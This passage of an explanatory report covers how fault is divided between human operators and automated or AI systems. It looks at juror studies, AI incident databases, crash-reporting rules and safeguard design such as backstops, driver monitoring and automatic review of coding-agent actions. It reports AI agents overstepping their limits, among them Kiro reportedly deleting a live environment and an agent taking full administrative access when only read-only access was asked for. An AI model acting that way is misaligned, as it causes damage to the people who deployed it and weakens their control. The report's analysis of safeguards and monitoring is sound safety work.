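Participants in these experiments read a paragraph or a page, while jurors may hear days of evidence about what the developer knew and could have changed. The jurors in *Benavides* saw the car's log and heard experts on both sides. They put most of the fault on the driver, as one would expect from the experiments with supervised cars, but they also awarded punitive damages against Tesla, which those experiments gave no reason to expect.

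Jurors also have to agree on a verdict. According to research that Avery reviews, deliberation can clear up individual misunderstandings, and many jurors report changing their minds during a trial. But deliberation can also make a group's views more extreme, and a 1966 study found that the first ballot nearly always decides the verdict. If that is still true, the first impressions recorded in these experiments matter a good deal.

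Nguyen and colleagues cite studies of real juries that give further reasons for caution. In one, juries in states that bar victims with at least 51% of the fault from recovering damages were less likely to assign a victim more than 50% of the fault than juries in states without a bar. Real jurors may therefore adjust their findings more readily than the volunteers did, although the states could differ in other ways. In another study, jurors held companies to a higher standard than individuals, so it is doubtful that developers will escape blame as easily as they did in Avery's experiments. The same jurors were suspicious of injured people, much as the volunteers were hard on Mr V.

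The experiments are a better guide to which party will get more of the blame than to how much more. Nguyen and colleagues asked participants whether each party had caused the harm, should have prevented it and could have prevented it. Participants usually gave the larger share of blame to the party they rated worse on these questions. But when they rated two parties the same, the two shares were within 10 points of each other only 37% of the time. Someone who thinks the user and the developer behaved equally badly may still give one of them twice as much fault as the other.

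First impressions can also affect cases that settle before trial, as the claims against Uber and Cruise did. As Avery points out, lawyers and insurers base settlement offers on what they expect jurors to think. If insurers expect jurors to blame the operator, they can offer a victim less for a claim against the developer, even if a jury that heard all the evidence would have awarded more.

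## What incident databases can and cannot show about fault

Incident databases are of limited use to insurers, regulators and researchers who want to know how often operators, rather than systems, cause accidents. Several organisations collect reports of harm involving AI, and a US federal order requires companies to report many crashes of automated cars. But the people who compile these records seldom know who was at fault, and most of their forms have no question about it.

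### Four collections and how they fill up

| | Who submits | What triggers an entry | Does any field separate operator error, misconfiguration and system failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone, subject to an editor's review | Harm or near harm that needed the AI to happen | No, though an added label may name "AI" or a human as main cause |
| AIAAIC | Volunteers, who also draw on press reports | A publicly reported incident or controversy | No, and the data are too thin to establish causes |
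| OECD monitor | Nobody; software gathers news stories | News of harm, or of a plausible risk of it | No |
| US crash reports | Companies named in a federal order | A crash with the automation on in the previous 30 seconds | No |

The AI Incident Database is a public archive of news stories, court filings and other documents. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to accept an event if the harm would probably not have happened in the same way without the AI. This but-for test admits accidents in which a careless operator was mostly to blame, and scams in which the software worked as designed, so the number of entries is not a count of system faults.

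Each entry names the alleged developer, the alleged deployer, the harmed parties and the systems involved. The guide defines a deployer as whoever selected, authorised, operated or used the system. An engineer who misused an agent and the employer who gave that engineer too much access would both go in the deployer field.

The rule on near misses also means that nobody can use the database to work out how often safeguards succeed. If a robot moves dangerously and a worker cuts the power, editors may record a near harm. But if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down, they usually record nothing, because the safeguard worked.

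AIAAIC, an independent collection covering AI, algorithms and automation, has similar limits. Ezell and colleagues include it among the databases that rely on published or volunteered information and lack the logs and system details needed to find a root cause. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that sorts news stories by industry, type of harm and the AI's task, with no human submitters. The OECD defines an incident as harm from the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system, so operator error and system failure both qualify.

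### The 30-second rule

The crash reports are more complete because companies that fail to file face penalties of up to $27,874 a day for each violation. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) lists the carmakers, software developers and robotaxi companies that must report. They must report a sufficiently serious crash if the automation was engaged at any time between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash. A failed attempt to switch the system on also counts as engagement.

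Because of the window, companies can't leave out a crash just because the system handed back control shortly before impact. Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before George McGee's car hit the Tahoe, so that crash would have counted if the order had existed in 2019. But the window also includes crashes in which the driver switches the automation off, drives for 25 seconds and then runs a red light. An entry therefore establishes that the system was on shortly before the crash, but not that the system contributed to it.

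NHTSA relaxed the order in 2025. Under the 2023 version, summarised by Ballard Spahr (2023), companies had one day to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital or involved a pedestrian or cyclist. Since 16 June 2025 they have had five days. The five-day rule also covers crashes that set off an airbag and, for cars with automated driving systems, crashes after which a vehicle needs towing. A tow alone does not trigger a report for a Level 2 system like Autopilot. When several companies are responsible for one car, usually only one now has to report.

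Another change, in June 2025, affects how fault appears in the data. Companies report less serious crashes of automated driving systems monthly, and they can now omit some if the damage is unlikely to exceed $1,000. They must still report such a crash if their car hit something or was the only vehicle involved. The omitted crashes are therefore mostly those in which someone else hit the automated car. A researcher comparing the years before and after the change could find that robotaxis hit something in a larger share of reported crashes, even if their driving had not changed.

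Companies can also ask NHTSA not to publish the software version, the crash narrative, or whether the car was inside its operational design domain. These details would be among the most useful for dividing fault. Card Sound Road lay outside Autopilot's domain, which was central to the claim against Tesla in *Benavides*.

### How the Kiro outage became an entry

AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) covers the outage that Amazon and the Financial Times's sources explain differently. Its summary carefully uses "reportedly" and "allegedly", and includes Amazon's position that the cause was user error. The entry links to five reports, but these appear to go back to only two original sources, the newspaper's informants and Amazon. Three are news articles about the Financial Times story, one is Amazon's rebuttal, and one is a personal blog post.

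The blog post *How an AI Bot Named Kiro Took Down AWS Cost Explorer* (2026) is the least careful of the attached reports. It states as fact that Kiro deleted the environment without asking permission and that another Amazon tool, Amazon Q Developer, was involved in a second outage. Amazon calls the claim of a second event "entirely false". The database's editors left that claim out of their summary, but anyone who searches the reports will find it.

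The OECD monitor's AI-generated entry, *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), reports "at least two outages" and attributes the harm to an AI malfunction. It mentions Amazon's explanation but treats the tool's actions as central. The OECD warns readers not to take the monitor's content as its official view.

Someone counting Amazon's AI-caused outages for 2025 would get at least two from the monitor, one from the AI Incident Database and none from Amazon. Adding more databases would not settle the count, because each new one may draw on the same articles.

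The dispute is even harder to see in the database's labels. A machine-made classification of Incident 1442 lists "AI" as the main cause. The field is supposed to record which entity is "presented" as the main cause, but the newspaper's sources name the AI and Amazon names a person. Anyone who adds up these labels will count the outage as caused by AI. The entry also lists Kiro among the alleged developers and deployers, although editors are supposed to list products separately under the database's own guide. Neither the engineer nor whoever configured the role appears in any field.

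The outage probably would not qualify if someone submitted it today. Editors created the entry in April 2026, and the October version of the guide excludes service outages unless they had a documented serious effect. Amazon says no customer asked about this one. A change in editing rules can raise or lower the count without any change in how AI behaves.

### Attempts to code the cause

Some researchers add causes to the records afterwards. The incident tracker at MIT uses a language model to read the AI Incident Database's reports, rate the severity of the harm and list possible causes. MIT states that the model agrees with a consensus of experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, but it has not yet published the figures. The comparison is hard to judge without them, because coders can often agree by chance. Two coders who each labelled 80% of incidents "AI" and 20% "human"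 at random would agree 68% of the time.

Human coders have mostly worked on questions other than fault. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) names two main classification schemes for the database, one for harms and one for the system's goals, methods and technical failures. For the first, two annotators classify each incident independently and others review their work, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1*. This procedure is sound for deciding who was harmed, but it would work less well for fault, since two coders who read the same one-sided article can agree and both be wrong.

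Labeling an incident with a single cause may be a mistake. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that an accident may have no single root cause in a failed component or an operator's error, and may happen even when every component works as intended. In Austin, a Waymo car passed a school bus after a remote agent gave it a wrong answer. A database coder who had to label the cause "human" or "AI" would leave out either the agent's error or the design that relied on the agent's answer.

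Aviation investigators can avoid choosing between operator and system fault by using the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System. The system, which Ezell and colleagues describe, records causes at four levels, and a cause at one level does not rule out causes at another. For the Tempe crash, investigators could list Rafaela Vasquez's streaming as an unsafe act, the long uneventful drive as a precondition, the failure to review camera footage as poor supervision, and the lack of a safety division as an organisational influence.

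### Cyera's 188 cases

The largest recent count of harm by AI agents comes from Cyera, a company that sells data security. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) started with 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, taken from the AI Incident Database, OECD trackers, the security press, safety research and online discussions among programmers. After a language model filtered and grouped the records, the research team reviewed the results by hand and kept 344 cases relevant to businesses. In 188 of these, they concluded that an AI system had directly harmed an organisation with no outside attacker.

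The 188 cases are a useful list of events to investigate, but they do not measure system fault. Halamish and Tokarev give no figure for agreement between reviewers. Their three main categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, and they do not explain how the total of 218 relates to either 188 or 344. One category includes systems that companies had deployed without access limits, which is at least partly the deployer's fault. Another includes customer records exposed through a publicly accessible database, a mistake companies made long before they had agents.

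Some of the details are also wrong or disputed. The study repeats the second Amazon outage and states that PocketOS permanently lost some data that Railway had restored.

Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases between January and November 2025, followed by a sharp rise from December. They link the rise to the spread of coding agents. That is plausible, but it means the number of accidents could have grown even if the risk per task stayed the same or fell.

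### Why the counts are not rates

To calculate an incident rate, a researcher needs to know how much a system was used. Suppose one company reports 50 crashes in 100 million miles and another reports 10 in 5 million. The second company had a fifth as many crashes but four times as many per mile. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that companies do not have to report their fleet size or mileage, so researchers cannot calculate these rates from the crash data alone. For AI agents, they would need the number of tasks attempted, ideally sorted by how much damage each could do. Developers may have this number, but incident databases do not collect it.

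Reporting is also uneven. A carmaker whose cars transmit data after a crash may learn of it within minutes, while another may never hear of a crash unless the owner complains. The first company will then appear to have more crashes. According to Atherton and McGregor, the AI Incident Database probably overrepresents English-language stories, famous companies and spectacular events, and probably underrepresents harm inside private organisations.

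Selective reporting can distort the division of fault as well as the total number of accidents. Of 100 accidents involving agents, half might be caused by a wrong setting and half by the agent's own decision. If journalists report 5 of the first group and 20 of the second, because an agent acting against instructions makes a better story, then 80% of the recorded accidents will look like system failures, although the true share is 50%.

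The sources also have their own interests. Amazon was defending a product when it blamed a user, and Cyera sells protection against the danger it counted. Mandatory reporting does not remove this problem, because the companies involved write the reports. Cruise's first reports left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

### The records an agent investigation needs

Better evidence would have to come from inside the companies. Ezell and colleagues' framework traces an agent's "cognitive errors" to contextual factors, such as an unclear task, and to system factors, such as faults in the scaffolding, the code that connects the model to its tools. They divide the errors into four kinds: missing relevant information, misunderstanding it, choosing a bad course of action, and carrying out a good one badly. "Cognitive errors" describes the agent's behaviour and does not assume that it thinks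 like a person.

Suppose a receptionist at a dental clinic asks an agent to cancel Dr Lee's Friday appointments because he is ill. The agent cancels every Friday appointment for the rest of the year, and the clinic loses $20,000. A news story would probably report that an AI had wiped the calendar. The records could support several explanations.

| Record | What it might reveal | Whom this would count against |
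|---|---|---|
| The receptionist's request | She wrote "all his Fridays" | The receptionist |
| The clinic's settings | Someone had turned off approval for bulk changes | The clinic |
| The calendar's reply to the agent | It displayed a whole series as one appointment | The calendar's supplier |
| The agent's written reasoning | It noted two possible meanings and guessed | The agent's developer |
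| The developer's change log | A recent update had removed a confirmation step | The agent's developer |

More than one row could be true. The first three rows all describe contextual factors, but each points to a different party. The framework is therefore more useful for explaining an accident than for assigning responsibility. An investigator would still need to find out who chose each setting and why.

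Ezell and colleagues recommend that every incident report identify the exact model and system version and the tools the agent could use. Developers and deployers should keep more sensitive material for investigators, including full prompts, reasoning, tool responses and a record of how the agent got its access. Investigators may need the same version of the model to rerun the task. The agent's written reasoning helps with all three kinds of factor, though it does not always reflect what produced the agent's action.

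These records may not last long. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some business customers could arrange for it to keep none. The press reported the Kiro outage about two months after it happened. Under a 30-day limit, the log of a similar accident could be gone before anyone outside the company knew to ask for it. Keeping everything for years would put users' privacy at risk, because prompts often contain private information. Ezell and colleagues suggest longer storage for riskier work, such as tasks in which an agent can spend a user's money.

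### What aviation does differently

Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics in the United States can report their own mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes names before sharing the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

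This gives investigators an operator's own account of an error that did no harm, which news stories rarely contain. An engineer who had nearly let an agent delete a live database could explain that the approval screen was confusing, or that everyone on the team clicked through it. Ezell and colleagues found no secure system of this kind for AI incidents. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the authorities, but that duty falls on companies and doesn't cover near misses.

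Confidential reports cannot show how often incidents happen, because people choose whether to file them. Aviation accident rates come from combining mandatory accident reports with records of passenger miles flown. Deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, according to the AI Incident Database. A court also could not use NASA's confidential reports to divide fault for a particular accident, because people file them on the understanding that nobody will trace the mistake back to them.

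## Designing defaults that tolerate human error

Even without exact incident rates, designers can expect some operators to look away, misread a screen or leave a password in the wrong file. They can prepare by designing systems so that one person's foreseeable lapse is not enough to cause serious harm. The delivery robot does not meet this standard, because one click was enough. It would meet it if it slowed to a crawl whenever its obstacle sensor was off, even though its operator could still make the same click.

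### Where the principle comes from

*Hierarchy of Controls*, from NIOSH, the US institute for workplace safety research, applies this idea by ranking five kinds of precaution from generally most to least effective: elimination, substitution, engineering controls, administrative controls and personal protective equipment. In a robot cell, elimination might mean a process that never jams, so nobody has to enter, and substitution might mean a robot too weak to crush anyone. An interlocked gate is an engineering control, a lockout procedure is an administrative control, and a helmet is personal protective equipment. Procedures and helmets rank low because they protect only people who use them correctly every time. An earlier edition of *Hierarchy of Controls* adds that elimination and substitution may be cheap while a process is still being designed but tend to be the hardest to add later. The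 manufacturer is often the only party involved during design.

In computer security, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out design principles that programmers still use. One is fail-safe defaults, which means basing access "on permission rather than exclusion", in the wording of *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems*, a set of lecture slides on the paper. The reason is that if an administrator forgets to put someone on a list of permitted users, that person can't get in and complains, whereas someone left off a list of banned users gets in and nobody may notice. Another principle, least privilege, limits the damage when a mistake does get through. A third, separation of privilege, requires two parties to agree before anything dangerous happens, as with launching a missile.

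### Seven safeguards and how each one fails

An interlock protects even a worker who has forgotten that the machine is running, and designers usually wire it so that a broken cable also stops the machine. But the interlock cannot detect a person behind a closed gate, and workers may bypass it.

A car can restrict its automation to its operational design domain by checking its position against a map and engaging only where the map allows it. Ford does this with the hands-free mode of BlueCruise, its driver assistance system. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) praises the restriction because it does not depend on drivers obeying a manual. But a map can miss temporary changes. In one crash in the report, a Ford Mach-E in hands-free mode hit stationary cars in Philadelphia at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. The road was on Ford's approved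 list, and the system had no special rules for work zones.

Driver monitoring, unlike an interlock, can only bring a person's attention back, and the person may be too late or may not respond.

Permissions can be narrow, and they can expire so that a token left in a file is useless a day later. Both limits are inconvenient, so people ask for broad permissions to avoid repeated requests and set long expiry times after an expired token stops a job halfway through. Agents may also seek broad permissions. In an example from Anthropic's staff, someone asked the company's coding agent for read-only access to billing records, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. Expiry also gives little protection against an agent that can cause damage in seconds.

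With delayed deletion, a system hides the data immediately but keeps it for a set period, as Railway now does for 48 hours. Separate backups allow recovery if nobody notices the mistake before that period ends. Neither safeguard works if the credentials that delete the data can also erase the backups or shorten the delay, and a backup that nobody has tried to restore may be useless. Neither can undo a leak, because they can't remove the copies strangers have already made.

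A second approver can catch what the first person missed, but only if the approver checks the request. A reviewer who trusts a careful colleague may approve a request unread, and the first person may take less care because a review is coming. Requiring a second approval also does not help if one person or agent can use both accounts.

Confirmation prompts are the weakest of the seven, because they rely on the person making the error to notice it. They work best when they are rare and require some thought, for example by making the user type the name of the database to be deleted.

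### What a backstop is worth

Suppose an AI system takes 1,000,000 actions and makes 100 errors that a person has to catch. The operators miss 20% of these, so 20 errors get through. A backstop (a safeguard that acts after the operator has missed an error) stops 90% of those 20 when it is on.

If the backstop is on by default and 95% of users keep it on, it stops 20 × 0.95 × 0.9 = 17.1 errors, which leaves 2.9 harms. If it is off by default and 60% of users switch it on, it stops 10.8 and leaves 9.2. Leaving it off by default therefore leads to about three times as much harm with the same software.

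| | System errors | Operators miss | Backstop on for | Harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backstop | 100 | 20% | Nobody | 20 |
| Off by default | 100 | 20% | 60% of users | 9.2 |
| On by default | 100 | 20% | 95% of users | 2.9 |
| Better system, complacent operators, no backstop | 50 | 40% | Nobody | 20 |

The calculation assumes that the backstop stops errors that people miss at least as often as errors they notice. If the same dark camera image fooled both the person and the backstop, and the backstop stopped only half of the errors that people miss, the better default would leave 10.5 harms. The calculation also assumes that users who turn the backstop off are no more careless than other users. If that 5% of users were responsible for a fifth of the misses, 5.6 harms would remain.

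In the last row, the developer has halved the number of system errors. But the operators have grown used to a more reliable system and miss twice the share of the remaining errors, so the number of harms has not changed.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group, lent drivers cars for a month. By the end, those using Volvo's Pilot Assist, which steers and controls speed, were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, according to The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Study Underlines the Perils of Driver Disengagement* (2020). Adaptive cruise control alone did not have this effect, as IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports. The study suggests that developers will get less than the full benefit of better systems if they leave people as the only check. It does not prove that better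 systems bring no benefit, because disengaged drivers still notice some hazards.

### The Autopilot investigation and recall

The federal investigation of Tesla's Autopilot is the largest test of a safeguard that relied on human attention. NHTSA had closed an earlier investigation, opened after a fatal crash in May 2016, without identifying a defect trend. It reviewed 956 crashes for *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) and reached a different conclusion. Investigators excluded 489 of them for reasons such as missing data or another vehicle being at fault. In 211 of the remaining 467, the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In 145, the car lost traction on a slippery road, and in 111, the driver accidentally turned off Autosteer.

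NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes how investigators assessed whether drivers had time to react. In the 109 frontal crashes where they could measure how long the hazard had been visible, it was visible for at least five seconds in 59 and for more than ten in 19. In a group of 135 crashes, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all. The safeguard let drivers stop watching even when it worked as Tesla designed it, because they could still satisfy its checks that they were engaged.

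These figures come only from crashes, so they cannot show how often drivers using Autopilot looked up in time to avoid one. NHTSA could not calculate a reliable crash rate because Tesla mostly received data from crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and only 18% of crashes reported to police involve airbags. The agency relied on how the crashes happened and on a comparison with other carmakers, which found Tesla's checks on drivers weak compared with theirs. Autopilot also switched off its steering when drivers adjusted the wheel themselves. The other systems that NHTSA tested let drivers steer and then resumed, which encourages drivers to stay involved.

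Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars in December 2023. The new software made warnings more prominent and added checks when drivers used Autosteer away from controlled-access highways, but it did not confine Autosteer to those highways. It could also suspend drivers who repeatedly didn't pay attention, according to Teslarati. By the end of 2025, Tesla had updated 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026); few recalls that require a garage visit come close to that rate.

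In April 2024 NHTSA opened a review of whether the recall had worked, after 20 further crashes and its own early tests of updated cars. Its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) notes that part of the remedy applied only if the owner opted in, and that the driver could easily reverse it. For that part of the fix, Tesla thus chose a design closer to the table's 60% row than its 95% row. Twenty crashes, none with a recorded injury, are too few among two million cars to establish that the recall failed. No outcome of the review had been reported by early December 2026.

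Later counts do not settle the question. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reports 236 crashes of Teslas using driver assistance in July 2026, four of them fatal. The total combines Autopilot with Full Self-Driving, a more capable system, and does not account for how far the cars had driven. According to *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (Claims Journal, 2026), US Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi cited 43 videos in September that appear to show people asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. He asked regulators to make manufacturers prevent "foreseeable misuse". The videos are good evidence that drivers can still get past the checks, but not of how many do.

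### Trials of driver monitoring

Cameras detect driver inattention better than steering-wheel sensors do. In tests for *Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring Systems* (2022), by the American motoring association AAA, researchers took their hands off the wheel and looked down or away on a California toll road while a colleague watched the traffic. Two cars with cameras alerted them about 50 seconds sooner than two cars that measured only steering input. At the test speed of 63 mph, a car travels almost nine-tenths of a mile in that time. When the researchers tried to fool the systems, the cameras still allowed more than two minutes of inattention on average, and the steering sensors allowed more than five.

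Ordinary drivers may learn to get around a system without intending to cheat. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) followed 14 people who drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month, when Autopilot monitored drivers only through the steering wheel. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of first reminders rose by 26%, while the rate of reminders that escalated fell by 64%. The drivers had learned how long they could wait before nudging the wheel, and they spent more of the time around each alert looking away or doing something else. A developer who looked only at the fall in escalated reminders might think that the drivers had become more attentive.

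A camera can be fooled in a similar way. In San Antonio, Texas, in February 2024, another Ford in hands-free mode hit a stationary car and killed its driver. In the last five seconds, the Ford's driver looked at the road three times, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds, and at the central screen for the other four seconds. The NTSB found that each glance at the road restarted the timer for an alert. In Philadelphia, the driver was probably holding a phone at the top of the steering wheel, and investigators showed that the camera system would have classified this as looking at the road.

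Euro NCAP, Europe's main car safety rating programme, requires more. To earn its top rating, a car must detect when a driver has looked away from the road for a total of ten seconds out of thirty, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The San Antonio driver would have reached that threshold, having looked away for 14 to 20 of his last 30 seconds. But he had received two alerts in that time, so it is uncertain whether another would have saved anyone.

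Alerts seem to work better when someone besides the driver also receives them. In an Australian truck fleet, alarms in the cab reduced drowsiness episodes by 66%, and by 94% when the company also received the alerts and could phone the driver. These results may not apply to private motorists, because the fleet already had a strong safety programme and private motorists have no dispatcher.

### Storage that starts private

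Amazon changed a default so that protection does not depend on anyone's attention. Its storage service, S3, keeps files in containers called buckets. New buckets had always been private, but one mistaken setting could open a bucket to the internet, and many companies exposed customer records this way. Amazon offered a master switch that blocked public access regardless of other settings. The switch was already on by default for buckets created on Amazon's website, but customers who created buckets with a program had to turn it on themselves. In April 2023 Amazon began turning it on for all new buckets.

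Publishing a bucket now takes two deliberate steps, removing the block and then granting access, so a mistake in only one of them exposes nothing. Users can still make a bucket public, for example to host a website. Amazon did not change existing buckets, so old mistakes remained, and a count of exposed buckets after 2023 would understate the effect of the change.

### Permission prompts that people stop reading

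Coding agents long relied on the weakest of the seven safeguards. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval before every command and file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* notes that this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes. The high approval rate does not by itself prove inattention, since most commands are harmless and deserve approval. Anthropic tested attention more directly by hiring 1,053 testers for a coding task and replacing one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time, so the 20% miss rate in the calculation above looks too low. Refusals fell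 from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode, in which a separate program reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible, or that reach outside the user's own systems. Readers can calculate all four combinations from the totals Anthropic published.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
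|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Auto mode blocked 89% of the commands overall and 88% of those that testers had approved, so its failures were nearly independent of theirs. Adding the testers' judgement to auto mode would have stopped only six more commands. The experiment is limited because Anthropic sells the product, the testers had no stake in the code, and the published results do not include how often auto mode blocks harmless commands. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have based that choice on the task.

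Developers have changed their defaults quickly. In 2025, Replit separated test databases from live ones, and Anthropic gave Claude Code a sandbox that lets it run commands within fixed limits without asking permission. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode as an option in March. In August it became the default for new sessions on individual and small-team plans, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a similar automatic review.

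If an approval prompt is the only safeguard, the developer can blame the user who clicked "approve". If the developer's own program approves most commands, "user error" is a much weaker explanation for harm from commands the program should have stopped. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, so a user who ignores that advice may share the fault.

### False alarms and disabled protections

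Dangerous actions are rare, so even an accurate backstop mostly stops harmless ones. If it wrongly stopped one harmless action in 1,000, it would interrupt about 1,000 of the million actions to prevent at most 18 harms. Uber and Tesla both cited false alarms as a reason to hold back automatic braking. In the IIHS trial, drivers received a warning roughly every three miles, and about half of those warnings came while they had a hand on the wheel. People who get many pointless warnings will look for a way to turn them off.

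A default that annoys people can lose much of its advantage over an optional safeguard. A quarter of interactive sessions with Claude Code, a coding agent, started with permission checks turned off entirely, and by June 2026 almost half of its command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without asking. If users kept the backstop on in only 75% of cases, 6.5 harms would remain instead of 2.9.

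The best answer is to choose safeguards whose false alarms do little harm. Delayed deletion interrupts nobody, and if the deletion was intended, the data is just stored for two extra days. Hard braking at 60 mph can itself cause a crash, so a system needs much better evidence before doing it. When a safeguard must interrupt people, they are likely to give the interruptions more attention if these are fewer and more specific. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who lets auto mode handle all his own code but reviews each action himself when the work affects other teams.

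### Lost usefulness and careless operators

Some protections make a product less useful. Keeping Autosteer off rural roads would take it away from careful drivers too, and workers will soon remove a machine gate that blocks their work. Designers should look for restrictions that remove the danger but leave the task possible. Safety and convenience can also coincide. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, although early adopters may have been more productive anyway.

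A more serious objection is that people take less care when they are protected. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said in March 2026 that hands-free systems do not improve safety because their users often pay less attention (Associated Press, *Citing PA crash, federal safety regulators say hands-free driving doesn’t improve safety*, 2026).

In the calculation, the default backstop would leave 14.5 harms even if operators trusted it so much that they stopped checking and missed all 100 errors, fewer than the 20 without it. A backstop that works regardless of the operator's attention can therefore reduce harm even if it makes operators much more careless. Driver assistance does not tolerate such carelessness, because it adds convenience but leaves the driver as the main protection against whatever the system fails to handle. The argument also fails if people wrongly believe a backstop is on, so a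 system should show clearly when it is off.

### When to allow an override

An override should exist when the safeguard could cause harm or makes legitimate work impossible. A driver must be able to stop a car from braking for a plastic bag, and a technician may need power to free a stuck robot. Convenience alone is a poor reason for an override if the possible harm is serious. Ford's automatic emergency braking comes on each time the car starts, but drivers can turn it off even while BlueCruise is steering. Neither driver in the two crashes had turned it off, but the NTSB still asked Ford to keep it on whenever BlueCruise is in use, because a driver who is not steering is most likely to need it.

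A well-designed override is narrow and temporary, and it reduces what the machine can do. The delivery robot's operator could dismiss one plastic bag at a time, or switch off the sensor for two minutes at crawling speed, after which the sensor would turn back on automatically. If a mistake would be irreversible, a second person should have to approve the override. Claude Code's auto mode never approves certain actions, such as sending private code to outsiders. A user who wants to take such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally, which makes it hard to claim afterwards that the agent decided alone.

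A record of each override gives investigators evidence for the substitution test. It should include who used the override, when, for how long, what warning they saw and which software version was running. It could then show whether 45 of 50 operators switch off the robot's sensor every week or only one does. The record also shows what the developer knew, as the log of George McGee's 23 strikeouts did.

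Companies may prefer not to keep evidence that could be used against them, and American law does not require carmakers to record it. In San Antonio, the BlueCruise module did not capture the crash, and in Philadelphia it kept only two seconds of data from before impact. Without Ford's help, investigators could not have established that hands-free mode was on in either car. They also had to infer whether the Philadelphia driver had been using Ford's speed-limiting feature, even though the NTSB listed the way Ford combined that feature with BlueCruise as a contributing factor. The European Union already requires new cars to record the state of their safety systems for the 30 seconds before a crash. NHTSA planned to propose a rule on recording data from driver assistance systems, but dropped it from its agenda in 2025.
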